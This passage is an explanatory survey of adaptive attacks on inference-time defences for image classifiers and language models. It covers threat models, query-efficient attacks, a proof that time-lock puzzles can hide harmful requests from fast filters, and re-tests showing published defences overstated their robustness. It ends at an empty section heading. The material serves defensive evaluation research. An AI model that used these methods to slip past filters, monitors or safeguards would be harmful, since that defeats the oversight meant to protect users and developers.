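# Adaptive attacks on inference-time defences, and the limits on attackers' access to deployed AI systems

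## What inference-time defences, adaptive attacks and attacker access mean

Inference is the stage at which a trained AI model is in use, when a person or program sends it an input and it returns an output. An inference-time defence protects against misuse at this stage, acting on each exchange as it happens. Developers can also make a model harder to misuse by training it differently, but they do that work before the model is put into use.

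Most of the research concerns image classifiers and large language models. An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Attackers usually target it with adversarial examples, which are pictures with alterations too small for a person to notice that make the classifier give the wrong label. Large language models produce text, and many now also operate software on a user's behalf. Attackers target them with jailbreaks, which get a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block, or prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a web page or an email to make a model that processes it act against its user.

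The word "adaptive" means different things for defences and attacks. An adaptive defence changes the input, the model or the response according to what arrives, while a static defence treats every input the same way. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. A spam filter with a fixed list of banned words is a static defence, and a spammer who studies the list and misspells those words to get past the filter is mounting an adaptive attack. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use the term more loosely, for any attack that uses earlier replies to choose the next query. A generic attack program can do that without taking any account of the defence.

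### Kinds of defence

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, divide adaptive defences for image classifiers into two families. Input purification alters the image before the model receives it. A typical purifier tries to remove the attacker's alterations by making the image more like an ordinary photograph in several small steps. Model adaptation changes the model's parameters or its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. One such defence adds a small correction at each layer of the network to bring the activations closer to a normal pattern. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), however, reserves "inference-time" for defences that leave the parameters unchanged, which would exclude some model adaptation even though it happens while the model is in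 use.

Randomisation makes the defence unpredictable. A classifier might shift and rescale each picture by a random amount before labelling it, so an attacker cannot know in advance which version the model will process.

Filters accept or reject a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model. A simple input filter for language models computes the perplexity of a request, a measure of how improbable the sequence of words is, and rejects text that scores too high, such as the gibberish that some automated attacks produce. Output filters range from a second language model that classifies each reply as safe or unsafe to a simple comparison with a list. In the 2026 study *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, a filter of the simple kind checked every reply against a set of known secrets. No secret leaked in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the test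 eventually failed. The method works because the defender can list everything that must not get out, which nobody can do for harmful advice in general.

Commercial services differ in how much of their filtering customers can see. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Amazon sells a configurable filter layer, OpenAI offers a free moderation service that developers call themselves, and Google lets customers set blocking thresholds for four categories of harm, while Anthropic runs its filters on its own servers, out of customers' view. Filters from more than one company can also apply to the same model. Google runs its own classifier for suspected child-abuse images on inputs to the Anthropic models it hosts, separately from Anthropic's filtering.

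Unlike an ordinary filter, which judges one message at a time, a stateful detector keeps a history of queries and checks it for signs of an attack in progress, such as two hundred nearly identical pictures from one account within an hour.

Extra reasoning is the newest approach and applies only to language models. The model uses more computation before it answers, for instance by drafting a reply, criticising it and revising it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security ("SoK" stands for systematisation of knowledge), classifies this as self-refinement. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) describes a related defence that steers the model's reasoning as it happens, which a filter cannot do.

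Language model developers also have a tool with no real counterpart in image work, the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, count it as a separate class of defence. They also point out that many inference-time methods run the model several times, or call auxiliary models, to guard against a single harmful request. The defender has to do this extra computation for every harmless request too.

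### What one query tells an attacker

Whether any of these defences works depends on what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A threat model specifies these things. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of security is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

The most common way to describe an attacker is by their access to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and internal states, and can compute gradients. With black-box access and scores, the attacker submits inputs and receives the probabilities the model gives to each possible class or word, or the raw scores behind them, called logits. With black-box access to final output, the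 attacker receives only a label or a text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds a grey-box category for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters.

The levels of access differ greatly in how much an attacker learns from a single query. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, is stored as 3,072 numbers. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient in one pass, and the gradient shows whether to raise or lower each number and how much difference that would make. An attacker who sees only scores learns much less, for example that the probability of "cat" fell from 0.81 to 0.79, so the last change helped. Two such queries give the slope in one direction out of 3,072. Practical attacks sample random directions instead of working through them all, but they still need many queries to approximate the gradient.

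When an attacker sees only the label, most queries reveal almost nothing. If the label was "cat" before a change to the picture and is still "cat" afterwards, the attacker cannot tell whether the change helped. Attackers in this position therefore tend to start with a picture that already gets the wrong label and move it towards the original, checking at each step that it still gets the wrong label, as *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) describes.

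A language model's final output carries more information than a label, since a refusal may come with a reason or half an answer. Kaneko and Baldwin measured how many bits of information about the attacker's target each reply leaks. They also counted the queries that attacks on seven models needed to jailbreak them, extract hidden system prompts or recover text that a model had supposedly unlearned. Attacks that used only the answer text needed about a thousand queries. With logits they needed about a hundred, and with the model's full reasoning a few dozen. So a service that displays its model's reasoning gives attackers much more information than "final output only" suggests, even if it never shows a probability.

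The ratios are more reliable than the counts, because the models included GPT-4o mini and others that are now well behind the frontier, and a jailbreak counted as successful if a moderation classifier flagged the reply as harmful. Getting a flagged reply is easier than getting one that would help someone do harm.

### Four separate limits

Real attackers face at least four limits that vary separately: knowledge of the design, number of queries, detail of the feedback and computing power. Attackers therefore can't always be ranked from strong to weak on a single scale of access.

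Suya and colleagues, who surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers, give examples in which an attacker faces one limit on access without another. Someone who runs a model on their own machine inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of the processor, can query it without limit but cannot read its parameters. A malware author trying to evade a company's scanner may be unable to query it at all before sending the malware. A customer of an online service falls between these cases and can keep querying the model until the price, the rate limit or the fear of raising suspicion stops them.

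Attackers can often substitute one resource for another. An attacker with few queries but plenty of computing power can build a surrogate, a local model that resembles the target, attack it with full access, and send only the finished result to the real system. This is a transfer attack, and its success depends on how alike the two models are. Substitution matters because some attacks need a very large number of queries. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a well-known gradient-based attack on language models, runs for 500 steps with 512 queries at each step to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens (words or fragments of words). That makes 256,000 queries, which an attacker can run on their own hardware given enough time and electricity. Sending that many to a commercial service would leave a quarter of a million entries in its logs.

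Evaluators deliberately ignore limits on an attacker's computing power more often than any other limit. Nasr and colleagues grant their attacker large resources because they want to know whether a defence can fail, and they leave open how hard that would be. They accept that a defence may legitimately rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but not if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in a day. That rule is sound for judging a design, but it doesn't show how many people would make the effort.

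### Adversarial risk, and why weak attacks flatter a defence

Ordinary testing measures a model's average performance by running it on a sample of inputs and counting the errors. The average is the wrong measure against an attacker, who chooses the inputs. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker may find it directly.

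For image classifiers the standard measure is adversarial risk:

R(f) = E [ max L( f(x + δ), y ) ], where the maximum runs over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In this formula, x is a picture, y is its correct label and f is the classifier. δ is the attacker's alteration, and ε caps its size. A common choice of ε lets each colour value change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. L is the loss, which in the simplest case is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The inner maximum is the largest loss that any allowed alteration can cause for a given picture, and E averages this over pictures. With the simple loss, adversarial risk is the share of pictures for which some allowed alteration produces a wrong label, and robust accuracy is the remaining share.

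Robust accuracy depends on the worst permitted alteration to each picture. No one can try every alteration, so testers run a particular attack and record how often it fools the classifier. Because the attack may miss harmful alterations, the test can overstate robustness but cannot understate it. Suppose that 60 pictures out of 100 have at least one permitted alteration that fools the classifier, and the tester's attack finds one for 25 of them. The tester will report a robust accuracy of 75 per cent when the true figure is 40. The tester can reduce this error only by using a better attack, not by testing more pictures.

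Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used "obscurity" to mean this gap between the true adversarial risk and the risk that a given attack reveals. They showed that two defences owed most of their measured robustness to obscurity, because they made harmful alterations harder to find but no rarer. PixelDefend, a purification defence, fell from 75 per cent robust accuracy under its original evaluation to less than 10 per cent under their stronger attack, and a denoising defence fell from 75 per cent to zero.

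Attacks on language models have no equivalent of ε, the limit on how much an image may be changed. A jailbreak may share almost no words with the request it disguises, so any text is allowed if it still gets the attacker what they wanted. A judge, either a person or another model, takes the place of the correct label and compares the reply with the original harmful request. If the judge is accurate, the success rate of any one attack is still a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve. A careless judge can make the measured rate too high or too low, a source of error that image research didn't have.

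### Kerckhoffs's principle

The reason for assuming that an attacker knows the defence comes from military codes. In 1883 the Dutch linguist and cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for army ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By "the system" he meant the tables, dictionaries and machines, not the key. Too many people carry the equipment for it to stay secret through a campaign, but correspondents can change a key.

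Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning and say that testers should assume the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and queries cannot extract it. Fresh random numbers for each input qualify, but a single fixed pattern added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

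Kerckhoffs also answered an argument that modern defenders still make in different terms, that a protection need only slow the enemy down. Some officers argued that a cipher was good enough if it held for three or four hours, since orders soon go out of date. He replied that some messages matter for longer, and that an enemy who has worked out one message can read every later one in the same key. A jailbreak that works on many requests is similar in that the attacker only has to find it once.

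Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the attacker knows the design, not that the attacker has unlimited queries or detailed feedback, though people sometimes read it more broadly. His first requirement was that a cipher be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically. Resistance to a white-box attacker implies resistance to a black-box one, as Carlini and colleagues observe, but the converse does not hold. A defence that fails against an attacker who has its source code and gradients cannot be called secure by design, but it may still stop an outsider who has forty queries and one account.

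### How adaptive testing became the norm

Researchers working on image classifiers learned to test defences this way through a series of public failures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting adversarial images against attackers who were unaware of the detector, who knew its type but not its parameters, or who knew everything about it. They defeated all ten with attacks designed for each one. One detector caught 98.5 per cent of attacks on images of handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner targeted the classifier and that detector together, every attack succeeded, and the images needed only about 10 per cent more distortion than before.

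A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference, all described as able to withstand white-box attackers. Seven appeared strong because they disrupted the calculation that attacks use to find harmful alterations, although those alterations still existed. The paper calls this effect obfuscated gradients. A denoising step can cause it if nobody can compute a gradient through the step. Because a denoised picture is nearly the same as the original, an attacker can approximate the gradient by computing it as if the step were absent. For randomised defences, an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. The new attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. The remaining two of the nine relied on adversarial training, in which developers train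 the model on attacked pictures, so they are training-time rather than inference-time defences.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences whose inventors had tested them with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they examined. Many inventors had reused an adaptive attack written for an earlier defence without reworking it for their own. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated. They also concluded that nobody had yet shown the underlying ideas to work, though not that the ideas were worthless. Croce and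 colleagues later ran the same kind of test on nine defences that adapt to each input.

Researchers working on language models at first neglected much of this. Nasr and colleagues, who broke or badly weakened twelve language model defences in 2025, found that most inventors were again testing against fixed collections of old jailbreaks, or running generic attack programs with small budgets. This happened partly because language model defences are harder to test properly. Against image classifiers, a program that needs little computation finds harmful alterations far better than any person could, so a proper test takes an afternoon of coding and some computer time. Automated attacks on language models are slow and unreliable, and skilled people routinely outperform them, which makes a proper test expensive and hard to repeat.

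## What theory says about defences that respond and attackers with limited queries

A defender who cannot build a model that withstands every attack might still benefit from responding after the attacker's input arrives, or from limiting how often the attacker can query the model. Theorists have proved results about both approaches, and about the filters that many services use. Most of the proofs concern simple learners or specially constructed models, so how far each result applies to a deployed system depends on its assumptions.

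### The order of play

A small game shows why moving second helps. Suppose an attacker can alter a picture by adding fine grain or by rotating it slightly. Before the classifier labels the picture, the defender can either smooth it, which removes only the grain, or straighten it, which removes only the rotation. The defender loses 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right.

| | Defender smooths | Defender straightens |
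|---|---|---|
| Attacker adds grain | 0 | 1 |
| Attacker rotates | 1 | 0 |

If the defender commits first and the attacker knows the choice, the attacker picks the other alteration and the defender loses 1. If the defender moves second and can tell which alteration it faces, it loses nothing. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, apply the general form of this argument to models that retrain on the inputs they receive:

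max over inputs ( min over models L ) ≤ min over models ( max over inputs L ).

L is the loss. The left side is the loss of a defender who picks a model after seeing the attacked inputs, and the right side is the loss of one who commits to a model beforehand. A defender therefore never does worse by choosing after seeing the attacked inputs.

The left side understates the loss a real defender would face, though, because picking the best model for a batch of inputs requires the correct labels. If the set of models is rich enough, some model labels any batch perfectly and the left side is zero, but that doesn't help a defender find that model. A real defender sees only a picture and needs a rule, such as "smooth the picture if it looks grainy, otherwise straighten it". An attacker who knows this rule can rotate the picture and add a little harmless grain. The defender then smooths the picture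 but leaves it rotated, and the loss is 1 again. The attacker effectively moves second, because the defender fixed the rule in advance.

Randomness can preserve part of the defender's advantage. If the defender tosses a coin after the picture arrives, the attacker can cause an average loss of at most one half. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021) defines the game this way, with an attacker who knows the whole mechanism except the random draws the defender makes after the attack.

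Chen and colleagues also describe a problem in which moving second appears to help even without labels. The data form two clouds of points in many dimensions, and there are so few training examples that any fixed classifier does little better than chance under attack. Their defence waits for the test input and then builds two classifiers, one that labels it positive by a wide margin and one that labels it negative by a wide margin. It keeps whichever makes fewer mistakes on reserved training examples, and the defence's error is close to zero. But the proof requires that the attacker chose the input without knowing the reserved examples. If the attacker knows them and the rule, the defence is a fixed function from inputs to labels, so the lower bound for fixed classifiers applies.

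Their experiments showed a similar loss. One existing defence retrains the model around each input, and its robust accuracy on small colour photographs fell from 97.6 per cent to 8 per cent when the attacker simulated the retraining.

One result for models that generate text or other output is more favourable to defenders. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, construct a generative task on which a defender succeeds if it uses computation after seeing the input, but fails if it commits to a defence beforehand. This shows that responding to the input can give a defender an advantage, but not that any particular chatbot has that advantage.

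### Seeing the inputs and abstaining

A defender who may decline to answer can get a guarantee that holds even when the attacker knows the rule. In the setting of Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, the learner first trains a classifier h on n labelled examples. An attacker who knows h, the training data and the algorithm then replaces any number of n test inputs with anything at all, not just small alterations. The learner sees the whole batch without labels and chooses which inputs to leave unanswered. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the batch that it answers wrongly is at most ε*, and so is the share made up of untouched inputs that it declines to answer, where

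ε* = √( (2d/n) log₂ 2n ) + (1/n) log₂ (1/δ).

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

The algorithm searches the class for a second classifier that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. It declines to answer wherever the two disagree, then repeats the search on the remaining inputs until it finds no such classifier. The true labelling rule is in the class and agrees with h on the training data, so if h were making many mistakes on the remaining inputs, the true rule would qualify as a second classifier and the search would not have stopped. The algorithm still answers most untouched inputs because they resemble the training examples, on which it never abstains.

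The learner needs a batch because an attacker who finds a single mistake can repeat it thousands of times. Each copy may look normal on its own, so the learner has to see many together to notice that they form an unusually dense cluster. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat the square-root rate in general, except by logarithmic factors, and that a large training set cannot make up for a small batch.

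These assumptions are demanding. For a class with d = 10, a million training examples and a million test inputs give an ε* of about 2 per cent. If d is one million, which is modest for a neural network, reducing ε* to 10 per cent takes nearly seven billion of each. The true rule must also belong to the class. If the best classifier in the class is wrong on a share η of cases, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below the order of √η, so a 1 per cent error rate can become a combined rate of roughly 10 per cent. The guarantee also does not prevent an attacker from forcing abstentions on the inputs it has changed.

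Chen and colleagues tried a version of the algorithm on a deep network that classifies traffic signs. The algorithm accepted some imperceptibly altered pictures that the network misclassified, and it rejected every picture in a set with harmless changes such as slightly higher brightness. These results don't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover networks of that size or guarantee that harmlessly altered pictures will be accepted. The approach suits work that can wait, such as a nightly review of uploaded images, better than a chatbot that must reply immediately.

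### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

Many defences abstain without waiting for a batch, by trying to detect whether each input is adversarial. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detection is not much easier than giving the right label, even though the defender only has to notice that something is wrong. A detector is robust up to distance ε on a picture if it labels the original correctly and, for every alteration within ε, either gives the right label or rejects the altered picture. Anyone who has a detector that is robust up to ε on some share of pictures can use it to build a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2 on at least the same share.

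The construction first runs the detector on a picture that may have been altered. If the detector accepts the picture, the construction uses its label. If the detector rejects it, the construction searches for any picture within ε/2 that the detector accepts, and uses that picture's label instead. The search always succeeds, because the original is within ε/2 of the altered picture and the detector accepts the original. The picture it finds is at most ε/2 from the altered one, so it is at most ε from the original. Within that distance, the detector never accepts a picture with the wrong label. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, since a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

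This classifier is of little practical use because its search would take too long. A small colour picture has 3,072 adjustable numbers, and the detector is usually a neural network whose output depends on them in a complicated way. No known method can reliably find a picture the detector accepts, or establish that none exists, in a reasonable time. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector. Tramèr argues that researchers trying to build robust classifiers have been short of data rather than computing power, so an implausibly good classifier should arouse suspicion even if it is slow.

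He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75 per cent at a distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75 per cent at 1.45, but the best known classifier reached 30 per cent at that distance. Most of the developers had tested only against fixed attacks. For defences with mathematical proofs of robustness, the figures fitted the theorem well. A detector had 37 per cent robust accuracy at one distance, and a classifier had 39 per cent at half that distance.

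The reduction is a good way to spot inflated claims, but it does not prove that fast, robust detectors are impossible. It requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two points is never greater than the distance through a third. Jailbreaks have no agreed measure like this, so the theorem does not carry over to language model filters. It also does not cover what happens after an alarm, such as closing the attacker's account.

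### How many queries an attack needs

A limit on queries can protect even a model that would fail a white-box test. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) defines query complexity as the smallest number of queries with which some attacker can, with 99 per cent probability, cause at least half the errors a fully informed attacker could cause. The attacker sees only the model's labels but has unlimited computing power. It knows everything about the task and the training method except the training examples and any random numbers used in training. Because the definition already allows unlimited computation, building a surrogate model cannot reduce the number of queries needed.

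The bound comes from a counting argument. Call a rule for altering every possible input an attack plan. Each query has two possible answers, so q queries can lead the attacker to at most 2^q different plans. Different training samples produce different classifiers, and if no single plan works against more than a share s of them, an attacker who wants to succeed with probability 1 − κ needs

q ≥ log₂( (1 − κ) / s ).

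If each plan works against only one possible classifier in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries.

The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on the learning algorithm. Głuch and Urbanke studied a task in which the two classes lie along two parallel lines. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, has a boundary full of local detail, and an attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples to do close to the maximum damage. For a straight-line classifier on the same task, a fixed number of queries is enough, however much training data was used, because two binary searches locate the line. For a simple type of neural network separating two concentric spheres in d dimensions, they proved a bound proportional to d for a simplified model of its errors and conjectured that the true figure is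 nearer d².

They also describe a defence that adds randomness to any accurate classifier and at most doubles its ordinary error rate. The number of queries it is guaranteed to withstand is proportional to ε / (√d · ε′), where ε is the distance between the classes, d is the number of values in the input, and ε′ is the largest permitted alteration. For a picture with 3,072 values, √d is about 55. Ignoring a constant factor, a guarantee of a thousand queries would hold only for alterations tens of thousands of times smaller than the distance between the classes.

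These results support query limits in principle, but a company can't use them to decide where to set one, because they concern artificial tasks and attackers who want to cause errors across the whole range of inputs. Someone who wants a single harmful answer may need far fewer queries, and can spread them over several accounts unless the service links queries across accounts, for example through stateful detection. The bounds also assume that the attacker cannot obtain the trained model, so they don't apply once its parameters are public.

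Kaneko and Baldwin propose that an attack on a language model needs about log(1/ε) / I queries, where ε is now the acceptable chance of failure and I is the number of bits that each reply reveals about the attacker's target. In their experiments, doubling the leak roughly halved the number of queries for attacks that learned from earlier replies, but not for attacks that only paraphrased a request. The formula is better read as a description of how the number of queries grows as a service reveals less than as the strict lower bound they present. If one reply settles a yes-or-no question, one query is enough, yet the formula gives ten for a failure rate of one in a thousand.

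### What filters cannot guarantee

Limits on queries matter less if an attacker can write a harmful prompt that the filter cannot tell from an innocent one. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that such prompts exist for some language models if the filter runs much faster than the model.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. In the best-known version, the solver has to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but anyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and extra processors don't help. The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the puzzle's solution is the key. To hide the puzzle and the encrypted request,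 the attacker takes a program that writes innocent prompts by choosing randomly between words and uses them in place of its random numbers, so the resulting prompt looks like any other. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, but the model does, and it can then decrypt the request and obey it.

Ball and colleagues also prove results under other assumptions. Some cover every filter that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

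| What the defender filters | Filters that fail | Cryptographic assumption | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | The model solves the puzzle and obeys |
| Prompts | All that run in polynomial time | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | The attacker and the model share a secret key |
| Prompts | All that run in polynomial time | Public-key encryption exists | The model holds the private key |
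| Outputs | All that run in polynomial time, even if slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | Neither the filter nor the model can check directly whether an output is harmful |

Cryptographers widely believe all three assumptions. The further conditions are much harder to meet because they require a model built to cooperate with the attacker. Ball and colleagues accept that this model's behaviour is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks later. The theorem still allows defenders to give the filter as much computation as the model, inspect the model's internal states, or train the model to refuse the request once it has decoded it. Ball and colleagues object to the first option because a filter as capable as the model would also need aligning, and would make the untrusted model redundant. For a company that mostly trusts its model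 and wants a second check, however, the main objection is the cost of running such a filter.

The warning that does carry over is that a model can sometimes interpret a disguised request that a smaller, faster filter cannot. This claim is narrower than the title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025). The proof shows only that some models have no adequate fast filter, and it gives no rate at which real filters fail.

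Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, derive a different limit without using cryptography. If a model could produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one exactly when some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a ban on revealing any secret from a fixed list, but not for a ban on every program that would do harm when run, for the same reason that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Any filter for a policy that no algorithm can decide makes infinitely many mistakes.

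Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem puts no minimum on the average error rate. Infinitely many mistakes can still be a tiny share of what people actually ask for. The theorem also no longer applies if outputs have a maximum length, as they do in practice, because the forbidden texts then form a finite list, even if nobody could compile it. For models that operate software, Amer and colleagues favour controlling the actions themselves rather than judging beforehand the text used to request them. A monitor that can check and block each action before it happens can exactly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions, though someone still has to decide which actions belong in the set.

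## Re-tests of image classifiers that adapt to each input

A defence that adapts to each input can in theory outperform a fixed one, but existing ones may not. Croce and colleagues tested nine of them, published between 2020 and 2022, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries. They assumed the attacker had white-box access to the classifier, any helper networks and the adaptive procedure, but not to the random numbers that a defence draws as it runs. For eight of the defences, they let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, a common limit. They lowered the limit to 2 for the ninth because its inventors had reported only 11 per cent robust accuracy at 8.

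They also attacked each defence's static model, which is the same classifier without the adaptive part. Five of the nine defences used classifiers that adversarial training had already made robust, so the whole system could score highly even if adaptation contributed nothing. In the table, the three accuracy columns give robust accuracy in per cent, and the last column gives the time to classify a picture as a multiple of the static model's time.

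| Inventors | What the defence does to each input | Reported | Re-tested | Static model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Passes the classifier's features through a differential equation | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Wu and colleagues | Shifts the picture to weaken the classifier's first decision | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Alfarra and colleagues | Shifts the picture to strengthen the classifier's first decision | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
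| Hwang and colleagues | Shifts the picture until a detector rates it as clean | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Mao and colleagues | Restores regularities that natural pictures share | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Qian and colleagues | Shifts the picture once, towards what a detector rates as clean | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Chen, Li and Zhang | Corrects the activations at each layer | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
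| Shi and colleagues | Shifts the picture until two altered copies get similar outputs | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Yoon and colleagues | Adds noise and removes it in steps | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

Chen, Li and Zhang reported 50 per cent in their own test of their defence. When Croce and colleagues repeated the same test, they measured 34.5 per cent.

All nine defences were less robust than reported. None of the five built on a robust static model improved on it, and four did worse. Three of those four losses were two percentage points or less, so it is safer to conclude that these defences added nothing than that they did harm. The other four defences started from models with little or no robustness and added between 4 and 34 points, but they still ended far below the static models in the upper half of the table, which need no extra computation.

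### Why standard attacks missed so much

Most white-box attacks on image classifiers are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step many times:

x′ = Π( x + α · sign ∇L(x) ).

∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss for the current picture x. The sign function keeps only whether each colour value should go up or down, α is the step size, and Π moves any value past the permitted limit back to that limit. AutoAttack, the usual benchmark for static models, combines four automated attacks. Most of these rely on gradients, which adaptive defences often obfuscate.

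Long procedures are one cause of unreliable gradients. The defence of Mao and colleagues adjusts each picture in 40 small steps, and an attacker who wants the exact gradient has to compute it through all of them. By the chain rule, this gradient is a product of 40 factors. If each factor shrinks the gradient by a fifth, about one part in 7,500 remains, while factors that each enlarge it by a fifth make it almost 1,500 times larger. PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so it could still work if the gradient were uniformly too small. But the factors shrink some directions much more than others, and rounding errors then swamp the small values. Some operations have no useful gradient. For example, if a defence rounds each colour value to a whole number, a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output unchanged.

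The standard remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker computes the gradient through a simple substitute for the defence, usually as if the purifier p were absent:

∇ₓ L( f(p(x)) ) ≈ ∇_z L( f(z) ), evaluated at z = p(x).

BPDA works if the purifier p changes the picture only slightly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) examines how several purifiers change clean pictures. Blurring and JPEG compression leave a picture nearly as it was, so BPDA works well against them. Purifiers based on diffusion models, a type of image generator, restructure even a clean picture, which makes BPDA much less effective. For the defence of Shi and colleagues, Croce and colleagues improved the approximation by averaging the gradient over all the intermediate pictures instead of using only the last one, and robust accuracy fell to 3.7 per cent.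 In the original results, a single-step attack had often done more damage than PGD with many steps, which was a warning sign because PGD should do more damage when the gradient works.

Against random defences, attackers average the gradient over N runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

(1/N) Σ ∇ₓ L( f(pᵢ(x)) ),

where pᵢ is the purifier with its i-th set of random numbers. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of N, so 20 runs leave about 22 per cent of it and 200 runs about 7 per cent.

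The measured robustness of the defence by Yoon and colleagues depended heavily on how the attack computed gradients. The defence adds random noise to the picture and removes it in ten steps with a denoising network. It does this ten times and averages the classifier's answers. Yoon and colleagues attacked it with BPDA and EOT together and measured 69.7 per cent accuracy. Croce and colleagues noticed that BPDA was unnecessary, because every step is an ordinary pass through a neural network and has an exact gradient. Using exact gradients averaged over 200 runs, they reduced accuracy to 33.7 per cent in ten attack steps. The static model, an ordinary classifier, scores zero, so the defence provides some protection against the attacks tried so far, but it takes 176 times as long to run.

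An attacker can also avoid the defence's gradients with a transfer attack, which makes alterations against the static model and then uses them on the defended one. The same alterations often work on both. But transfer attacks can go wrong, as one did for Kang and colleagues. Their defence adds a layer governed by a differential equation, which pulls nearby inputs towards the same stable point and should therefore cancel small alterations. They attacked it with AutoAttack both directly and by transfer. When AutoAttack fails to fool the model it is attacking, however, it returns the original picture by default. The static model was already robust, so most of the pictures they transferred were unaltered.

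Croce and colleagues repeated the transfer with a version of PGD that returns the most damaging image it finds, even if the static model still labels it correctly. Robust accuracy fell to 52.2 per cent, below the static model's 53.9. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Lee and Kim later computed the gradient directly through the differential equation and measured robust accuracy of 49.3 per cent.

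The defence of Alfarra and colleagues is the clearest case of one that appeared to improve robustness but did not. It raises the classifier's confidence in the label the classifier first chose, so it almost never changes the label. Under the transfer attack, the defence and its static model had the same robust accuracy, 63.7 per cent.

These defences are slow to run, which makes all these errors more likely. An attack of 1,000 steps on the defence of Shi and colleagues takes roughly as long as half a million steps on its static model, and averaging over random runs multiplies the time further. Testers save time by using fewer steps or fewer runs, which weakens the attack and makes the defence look stronger than it is. Croce and colleagues also had to compromise, testing the defence of Mao and colleagues on batches of 50 pictures instead of 512 to fit it on one graphics processor. They acknowledge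 that this may have hurt the defence. They drew up a checklist for later testers. They did not reject the whole approach, because a defence that uses more computation might one day force the attacker to use even more.

### Defences that learn from the test batch

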